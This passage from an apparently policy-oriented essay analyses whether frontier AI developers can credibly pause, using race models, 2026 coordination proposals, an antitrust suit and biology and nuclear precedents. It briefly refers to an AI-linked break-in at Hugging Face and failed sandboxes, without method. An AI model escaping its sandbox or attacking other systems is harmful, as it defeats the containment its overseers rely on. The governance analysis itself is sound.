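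A rival that believes a pause therefore knows it can safely take the prize in the prisoner's dilemma, but has a reason to stop too in the assurance game. In the assurance game, it matters a great deal whether anyone can verify the pause. L counts only the developers' own losses, so, as in the earlier inequality for keeping a promise, companies that would leave most of the damage to others may keep racing even when the danger to the public is very large.

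Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in 2013. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, the probability from 0 to 1 that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. If no disaster follows, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much they mind losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

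Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it. A follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). It will hold back only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. In the model, extra teams can also increase the danger, and the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This counts against asking developers to publish their progress, although teams in the model cannot use the information to reach an agreement.

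The model gives Anthropic's argument only partial support. If the leader could commit to a safety level of 0.9, the follower would overtake it while cutting its own safety only to just under 0.7. The chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 40% to nearly 70%, while the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to about 0.35. This explains why a leader would refuse to stop, even though the world would be safer if it stopped. The result reverses if the follower is careless. A follower that always chose 0.3 would lose to a leader at 0.4 but beat a leader at 0.9, so the leader's caution would reduce the chance of a safe outcome from 40% to 30%. The case against pausing alone therefore depends heavily on the claim that rivals are less careful, and the evidence for that claim is mixed.

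A newer preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, models a two-player race in which losing control can do more harm than winning is worth. According to the New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the model also varies the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, or both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the other player races to catch up.

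In the preprint's model, subversion, the outcome Anthropic fears, ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would hurt it more. Cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end it. If that is right, showing rivals detailed evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could do more to protect a pause than export controls. But the model has only two players, while the frontier has at least five serious developers, so each has more rivals to worry about.

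### Are only cheap pauses believable?

Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to delay ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders can therefore believe a pause will last for roughly as long as the lead does, minus any margin the company wants to keep. By Amodei's figures, that is a few months at most against American rivals.

Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan. His company has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own.

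A short pause is believable partly because the company gives up little, but it can also serve the company's own interests. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its weights from theft, which could give a rival its whole lead in a day. A company that cared only about winning might make the same decision, so outsiders can believe it without much faith in the company's conscience. The four-month hold on Mythos also suggests that Anthropic will sometimes make a larger sacrifice, at least for a release.

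An inexpensive pause does little to change anyone else's behaviour. GovAI thought that a pause under the old pledge would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have spurred collective action. A six-week pause that barely troubles investors is a much weaker signal. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". A longer pause might persuade rivals to follow, but outsiders would have less reason to expect the company to complete it.

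### A scheme for pausing together

If no company wants to stop first, companies could agree to stop together. The most detailed proposal for this, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), predates the 2026 incidents by almost three years. It suggests that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that several companies pause if a model fails. The model's developer would stop training and deploying that model and others like it, restrict access to similar models it had already released, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same. Work would resume only after the developers had analyzed the capability, added safeguards and met agreed safety thresholds.

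Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. It could rely on public pressure alone, or developers could agree among themselves to take part. They could all hire the same auditor, which would test their models and tell every client when a model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pauses. They expect that without a law, compliance would depend on goodwill unless companies accepted further checks, such as protected reporting by employees or an outside body with power to see documents and interview staff.

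The scheme addresses much of the race argument, because the companies most likely to overtake the one that stops have to stop as well. But developers further behind can keep training until their models are "similar" to the dangerous one, so the leader loses its advantage even though none of them has crossed the danger line. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as similar. They also do not set the threshold for failing a test, which they call one of the hardest parts. It must be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the experts did not have to agree on what was sufficient.

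OpenAI carried out the first half of coordinated pausing in August 2026, when it stopped some of its work on Astra and told the public. The second half would have required Anthropic, Google and others to stop work on any models of similar ability until those models met a shared threshold, but no agreement bound them to do so. The break-in at Hugging Face would not by itself have triggered the scheme, because failed capability tests trigger it, not failed sandboxes.

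### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures by the next day. In the text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

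The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. According to an early count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Senior researchers were well represented. The letter probably drew much of its support because it asked for little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the wording played down the danger.

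"They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. He had a point, because Altman said at about the same time that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman may have meant only the model family behind the break-in, since OpenAI did not disclose its two-week RL pause until August 18. Either way, OpenAI had just slowed down alone, at least briefly, though it endorsed a letter about the pressure not to. The letter's claim is more convincing for pauses long enough to change a company's position in the race. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and the letter's only answer is its call for an international effort.

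### From public agreement to the White House accord

On September 3, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five signatories were state legislators, two from New York, two from Illinois and one from California. They wanted the companies to negotiate the framework, let third parties verify it, and keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability. They did not propose limits or say who should verify the framework. They presented it as a stopgap, saying AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

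Nine days later, on September 12, the chief executives seemed to agree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Elon Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Later that day Altman agreed, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

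Amodei proposed evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The second step addresses the race among developers in democracies, but it would allow only a limited slowdown. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he later put at six to 12 months. To get the extra year or two he wants, democracies would have to increase their lead, which is why he also supports tighter chip controls, or China would have to take part.

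China's official press was unreceptive. China Daily said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A rival has little reason to join a slowdown when those asking are also trying to widen the gap with it. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and Anthropic's November delay partly met that challenge.

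The White House accord of September 29 sets no limit on pace. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of companies pacing together. Each company is to run its own four layers of controls, and the only joint undertaking is to meet and establish standards and best practices for safety.

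The accord is 308 words long and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The paper also argues that the signatories already did most of what the accord asks and had publicly demanded more that month. Rugaber and colleagues report that, at the signing, Amodei said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The companies could still use the regular meetings to negotiate a pacing agreement, if their lawyers allow it.

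### The antitrust problem

American law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement under the statute by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

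On September 18, six days after the chief executives' statements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The suit alleges that the companies agreed to slow development, mainly on September 12, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The companies had not responded when the first reports appeared, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

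The claim looks weak on the facts known so far. The plaintiffs must show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to begin a case. Public support for an essay, with no figure or date attached, is weak evidence of an agreement. The alleged harm is also hard to see, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the suit was filed. A written agreement to delay training by a fixed number of weeks would be much easier to challenge, because a more precise and verifiable joint pause would look more like the kind of agreement the law forbids.

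ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons or asking the government for an exemption. They would therefore accept the unilateral pause that Anthropic says it cannot promise. Alaga and Schuett suggested that a shared auditor could avoid some antitrust concerns, because each company would deal with the auditor rather than with its rivals. That may help with sharing test results, but courts have also found that competitors made illegal agreements through a go-between.

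The companies disagree about how much permission they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start reassuring the public. That is true of admitting evaluators, but doubtful for an agreement to limit training.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government sponsorship and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Under his proposal, the agreement would fund independent testing and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. This would need a willing administration, but the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, and Trump responded to the September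 statements by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

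## When biologists stopped their own work

Biologists have twice agreed to stop a line of research, in 1974 and in 2012, though no law required it. In July 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) closed laboratories and froze some of its work in response to its own laboratory accidents. The biologists in 1974 and 2012 stopped because people feared what their experiments might lead to, so their pauses resemble Anthropic's November delay more than the halts of summer 2026, which mostly followed break-ins.

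### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1970 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that a colleague, Robert Pollack, phoned to dissuade him. Pollack worried that the new DNA could get into E. coli, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

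By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, into E. coli along with genes for antibiotic resistance. Other scientists began asking for plasmids, and some planned the tumour-virus work that Berg had given up. Berg said in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked researchers throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer signed although they had invented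 the method and had much to gain from carrying on.

The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. These conditions were no more exact than the restart conditions OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2026. But the signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, so they knew roughly when they would have to defend the pause to people outside their group.

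The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and drew about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most agreed to end the pause and let the majority of the work proceed with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air.

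The participants kept some experiments off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning toxin genes. They also expected to make research much safer by using specially weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory, and they agreed to share these freely. Research resumed under graded permissions about seven months after the letter.

On the day the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded work. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. Among other things, they defined a grade of E. coli weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the lab. According to Katja Grace, who studied the conference as a case of reducing a risk in advance, similar bodies in other countries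 also adopted the Asilomar recommendations.

The National Library of Medicine calls the pause "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan found no known violation of it, but nobody inspected laboratories to check. A later breach shows how long a violation could stay hidden. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the gene for rat insulin using a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. The team knew of the mistake by early March, and the head of the department discussed it with the NIH's deputy director. But the laboratory's leaders did not mention it when they announced the cloning in May, and the public learned of it from a Science reporter on September 30. A federal judge later relied on facts that the university's and the NIH's investigations had missed.

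Still, the San Francisco team gave up a valuable result. On March 19 it destroyed the bacteria containing the first cloned mammalian gene, then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically worse. Cook-Deegan judges that the breach was inadvertent and posed no real danger.

By then the NIH could also punish people. The Harvard researcher Charles Thomas, who called the dangers "imaginary", had his recombinant DNA grants frozen for five months over missing paperwork, though colleagues agreed that he had followed the safety rules. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, deliberately violating the guidelines. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so most researchers had a strong reason to obey.

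Fear of legislation mattered more to the guidelines than to the original pause. Cook-Deegan counts 16 bills in Congress, all introduced around 1977, and none became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, imposed its own moratorium and lifted it in early 1977. The 1974 pause depended mainly on the signatories' standing among their colleagues and on the promise of an early review.

Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter, argued against official guidelines at Asilomar, according to *Germline Gene Therapy* in Issues in Science and Technology, which describes the moratorium as damaging and its premise as exaggerated. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The scientists could not have known this in 1974, so it does not make the pause a mistake. But nobody learned whether the pause would have held if the dangers had turned out to be real.

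### The bird flu pause of 2012

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands reported altering the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. The US government had funded both projects, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes.

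A US advisory board recommended in December that *Science* and *Nature* remove details that could enable misuse before publishing the two papers. The board had no legal power over either journal, but both held the papers back while the argument continued. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They agreed to stop any work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and all experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other research on H5N1 continued.

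The signatories defended the research as safe and important in their announcement, and they stopped because of the "intense public debate" about it. The pause lasted a year, about six times as long as they had promised, though one might expect people who pause for that reason to resume as soon as attention moves on. In October 2012, in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”*, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow described it as a short-term moratorium that had been "extended indefinitely".

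The pause lasted so long partly because the researchers could not meet the conditions for restarting on their own. They had stopped to find "the best solutions" to the problems their work raised, and many of those had to come from governments and funders. Late in 2012, three leading researchers called for work to resume, arguing that the conditions "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met elsewhere. In December the NIH showed flu researchers a draft of its new funding rules. In January 2013 the original signatories and one more declared the pause over, except for American-funded work, which had to wait until the United States finished its rules. It finished them on February 21.

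Those rules required a review above the funding agency for projects likely to make H5N1 transmissible through the air among mammals. A project could receive funding only if, among other things, the virus could also arise naturally and no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein treats the rules as the basis for all later American policies on this kind of research.

Epstein mentions no breach of the pause. Any breach would have been hard to publish, because the journals, the advisory board and the funders were watching the field, and the two teams whose viruses had caused the dispute had signed. But the pause did not stop the knowledge from spreading. In March 2012, two months after it began, the advisory board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers in full, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6.

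### The CDC's closures in July 2014

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories disclosed several accidents. CDC staff had sent out anthrax samples they wrongly believed were dead, and a CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. Staff at another federal site found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. No CDC employee is known to have been infected, according to AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014).

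The CDC had already closed its bioterrorism laboratory in June, and it now closed the influenza laboratory too. On July 11 it also stopped all biological material from leaving its laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest. The freeze included laboratories that had made no mistake, but it applied only to transfers, and disease surveillance and reference testing continued.

The CDC defined its halt after the accident sensibly, because it allowed for the fault extending beyond the places where someone had noticed it. In July 2026, OpenAI instead assumed that the fault was confined to one service. It rebuilt that service and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after taking it offline.

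According to the CDC, its director, Tom Frieden, said the agency would lift the freeze one laboratory at a time, after confirming that each had made its corrections. On July 24 he cleared the first, a tuberculosis laboratory that kills bacteria with heat and sends them elsewhere for genetic analysis. MLO's *Safety protocols in place, first CDC lab resumes transfer of inactivated materials* (2014) reports that the CDC's internal working group had reviewed the laboratory's procedures. The agency named a panel of outside experts the same day (Russ, 2014, *CDC resumes tuberculosis lab transfers halted after anthrax mishap*), so the panel could have had little or no part in the decision.

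The freeze had no single end date, and in August it still applied to laboratories awaiting review. No breach of the freeze came to light, but the corrections were incomplete. In December 2014, workers at the CDC's Ebola laboratory sent material that may have contained live virus to a lower-security laboratory.

The CDC faced more outside pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. Federal law regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and inspectors from the Department of Agriculture investigated the anthrax accident and sent the CDC their findings on July 10. Frieden also had to answer to Congress. CDC staff who broke the freeze would have been disobeying their employer. The case is therefore poor evidence that a halt can hold without enforcement, though it is useful for learning how to run one.

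The CDC case also shows how much a halt depends on accidents being reported. Frieden said in The Scientist's *CDC Halts Hazardous Biomaterial Transfers* that senior CDC officials did not hear of the H5N1 contamination for six weeks. The CDC's own report attributed the delay partly to unclear rules, since the agency's guidance did not list unauthorized transfers of dangerous pathogens among the events that staff had to report.

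The conditions for resuming work are easier to define when a pause follows an accident. The CDC could ask whether a laboratory's method reliably killed the bacteria before samples left the building. Berg's group had no fault to repair, so it had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. AI companies faced both kinds of question in the summer of 2026. Checking whether a sandbox leaks is similar to the CDC's task. Judging whether training has made a model more willing to attack other systems is closer to the problem at Asilomar, where experts disagreed about a danger they could not yet measure.

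Frieden had strong reasons to halt work after three embarrassing disclosures, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. The biologists of 1974 stopped without that pressure, so their pause is better evidence of whether people will stop when they could easily continue.

### A halt backed by money

In October 2014, partly in response to the laboratory accidents, the White House stopped federal funding for some research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research. None of the accidents had involved altered viruses, but they had reminded people that even the best laboratories make mistakes, as experts said in CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*.

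This pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not take a refused project to another one. An agency head could make an exception only for work "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Work could restart only after a broad review and the adoption of a new policy. The review included two international symposia, a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits, and a report by the advisory board that had reviewed the H5N1 papers. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. Other agencies remained under the pause because they never set up the required review process.

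Withholding funding can sustain a pause for far longer than goodwill has, but only for work that the funder recognises as covered. Epstein reports that the department reviewed four proposals under its new policy in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected one. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review. The NIH also decided that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the later policy, and critics disputed the decision for years.

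A funding ban does not bind anyone who can find the money elsewhere. Cook-Deegan gives the example of in vitro fertilization. From 1980 the US government could not fund research on it because federal rules required approval by an ethics board that no longer existed. Private clinics paid for the research with patients' fees and other money. Congress's technology office concluded in 1988 that, without funding the research, the government had lost its most direct way to influence the field. The example also shows the danger of making a restart depend on a body that can be abolished.

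Federal policy has since become much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and notify their funding agency within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its existing federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects fall outside the rules.

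The NIH began suspending or ending projects in 2025 under an executive order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts worry the new restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

According to this policy itself, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Institutions with no federal life sciences money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. A frontier AI developer is in much the same position, because it pays for its training with investors' and customers' money.

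### Mirror life

A newer case of restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Most biological molecules come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in Science that such a bacterium could evade much of the immune system of humans and other species. Some of them recalled in Think Global Health that the group had estimated someone could build one within 10 to 30 years. Several of the 38 had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

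Nautilus reported that some researchers have since stopped work toward creating mirror organisms. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American science funder, has said it will not fund efforts to create them (*Hindustan Times' ‘Mirror life’*). In 2025, participants at a conference in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The July 2026 American policy lists creating mirror organisms as an example of research the government will not fund.

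No accident prompted the call for restraint on mirror life, and unlike the pauses of 1974 and 2012, it asks people to hold back before the dangerous experiment is possible. Promises are easiest to make at that stage, because no laboratory has to abandon a nearly finished organism and few careers depend on one. Whether the restraint is credible will become clear only when someone is close to success. In March 2026 a United Nations scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already made several of the necessary parts, BBC Science Focus reports.

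Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful, long-lasting drugs, and almost nobody wants to ban them. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes such molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early-stage research is premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium. If a laboratory promises only not to make the finished organism, it could complete every earlier step without breaking its promise.

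### What AI companies share with the biologists

| Halt | Trigger | Length | Restart condition | Known breaches | What held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Fear of new pathogens | About seven months | Better evaluation or containment, with a meeting planned for early 1975 | None | Leading scientists' example, a small field, a review soon |
| H5N1, 2012 | Public alarm over two studies | 60 days planned, about a year in fact | Agreed solutions, in practice new funding rules | None | Few laboratories, journals, public funders |
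| CDC, 2014 | Laboratory accidents | Varied by laboratory | Confirmed corrections in each laboratory | None | Managers' orders, inspectors, Congress |
| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | Laboratory accidents and earlier H5N1 dispute | More than three years | A new federal policy | None confirmed; one disputed grant | Control of federal money |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | A forecast of severe harm | No end date | Convincing evidence of safety | None | Scientists' agreement, funders, technical difficulty |

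Frontier AI developers are few, as the leading recombinant DNA and bird flu laboratories were, and AI researchers know one another, change employers and sign the same letters. But Berg could keep his promise by not doing an experiment, whereas a chief executive's promise has to hold despite objections from investors, colleagues and perhaps a successor.

University biologists also gain most from a discovery by publishing it, so they have less reason to break a pause secretly. A flu researcher who made a new transmissible virus during the pause would have had to explain when and how to publish it. AI companies can benefit from training without publishing. A better model can write code for its developer for months before any outsider sees it, and the finished product doesn't show which weeks the company spent training it. Even in biology, publication doesn't always expose a breach. In the San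 Francisco case, the team could publish the second, compliant cloning and leave out the first.

Both biology pauses covered all the main laboratories, so no signatory had to stop while a rival continued. Nobody suggested that the pauses were an illegal agreement between competitors, whereas AI companies face a lawsuit over much vaguer statements. AI companies also have no dominant public funder like the NIH that could cut off a developer's funding for restarting early.

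AI companies do share the biologists' fear of legislation, and that fear may be stronger now than it was in 1974. Several bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and a broken pause would strengthen their sponsors' case. But the threat may do little to restrain a company that expects a law regardless of what it does, or one that expects no law at all.

Two features of the 1974 letter would be easy for a developer to copy. Its signatories described the paused experiments precisely enough that anyone in a laboratory could tell whether a planned one was covered. OpenAI's phrase "certain frontier training" was too vague for outsiders to tell what it covered. The signatories also arranged for a wider group to reconsider the pause at a meeting within months. A developer could announce, on the day it paused, when outside experts would meet to review the evidence for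 restarting.

### Whether the pauses were easy because little money was at stake

The biologists gave up far less money by pausing than an AI company would. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that there had "as yet been no practical application" of recombinant DNA. The H5N1 researchers had no product, and both groups could work on something else during their pauses.

The earlier inequality for a developer's promise shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each week of forbidden work is worth $100,000 to a university laboratory, and that getting caught would cost it $10 million in grants and reputation. Cheating throughout a 30-week pause would gain it $3 million, so a chance of discovery above 30% would deter it. The developer in the earlier example gained $100 million a week, or $3 billion over 30 weeks. That is three times its $1 billion penalty, so even certain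 discovery would not deter it.

Biologists' conduct once money was involved partly supports the objection. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone insulin, which had obvious commercial value, and one of the two known violations of the guidelines occurred in that race. In fertility research, where patients were willing to pay, private work continued through the federal moratorium. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Regulation of Science* that the recent record, including the CDC accidents, seems to suggest that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they conclude from the history of the NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible.

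Still, the scientists of 1974 stood to gain from their work. Being first can make a career, and Cohen and Boyer's method was valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and the patents eventually earned more than $250 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The pause did not threaten Cohen and Boyer's claim to what they had already invented, so they could stop certain experiments without losing their lead. An AI developer has no comparable protection for a lead of a few months, which loses its value once rivals catch up.

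## When nuclear laboratories stopped work

The biologists' pauses cost little money. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs American nuclear weapons and makes parts for them, stopped much more expensive work in 2004 and again in 2013. Its director ordered both halts after accidents or safety failures, so they resemble OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in more closely than the Asilomar moratorium does. The US government owns the laboratory, and contractors run it under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that pays for the work.

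Los Alamos had no commercial rival waiting to overtake it. Restraint broke down in two cases where there were rivals: the attempt by physicists to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939, and the halt in nuclear weapons testing that governments began in 1958.

### The disks that did not exist

On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. On July 16 the director suspended all work except what he had designated critical.

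The laboratory and the NNSA then sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. The 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had all resumed by August 18. For the other 43, staff had to assess their own work, and a board of laboratory managers and NNSA officials reviewed the assessments. The director and the NNSA's local manager both had to approve each restart. Work with classified disks and drives also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy. The last activities returned to normal on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after the halt began.

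The halt was never complete. Managers exempted essential work, including explosive tests for a Navy warhead, which continued under special NNSA oversight. Some scientists kept working at other government laboratories.

Investigators found that the missing disks had never existed. The laboratory's inventory contained numbers for them, and employees had later falsified records to hide the mistake. So one of the two incidents behind the halt was partly a clerical error. But the reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting, and 3,047 that could wait. Nobody at Los Alamos could have ruled out a real loss within the 30 minutes set by OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, because the records they would have needed were false.

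The laboratory estimated that the halt cost $121 million, and the NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO judged neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had estimated rather than recorded the time staff spent on the halt. When the NNSA asked it to reconstruct several months of time sheets, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours. OpenAI's "great cost" is vaguer still, but even a public auditor with access to the laboratory's accounts could not establish what its halt cost.

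Los Alamos made up most of the lost time by the end of September 2005, partly by taking on more risk. Weapons programs canceled lower-priority tests and left scientists less time to study the results of the rest. One team planned to make 12 months' worth of plutonium cores in 10 months. An AI company that rushed to catch up after a pause could likewise lose some of the safety it had gained. The halt also did not stop staff from ignoring procedures. By November 2005 the laboratory had reported at least three more serious incidents in which they had done so, and one employee who had gone to hospital after breathing acid fumes did not tell management for seven weeks.

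The director had little reason to cut the halt short. His employer, the University of California, could charge the government for reasonable costs, and the NNSA tried to refuse only $14.3 million, or between 4% and 12% of the total, depending on the estimate. He would also have found it hard to restart early in secret. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2004), an independent federal body, had two full-time inspectors at the laboratory and planned to send more to watch the nuclear facilities restart.

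### The plutonium pause of 2013

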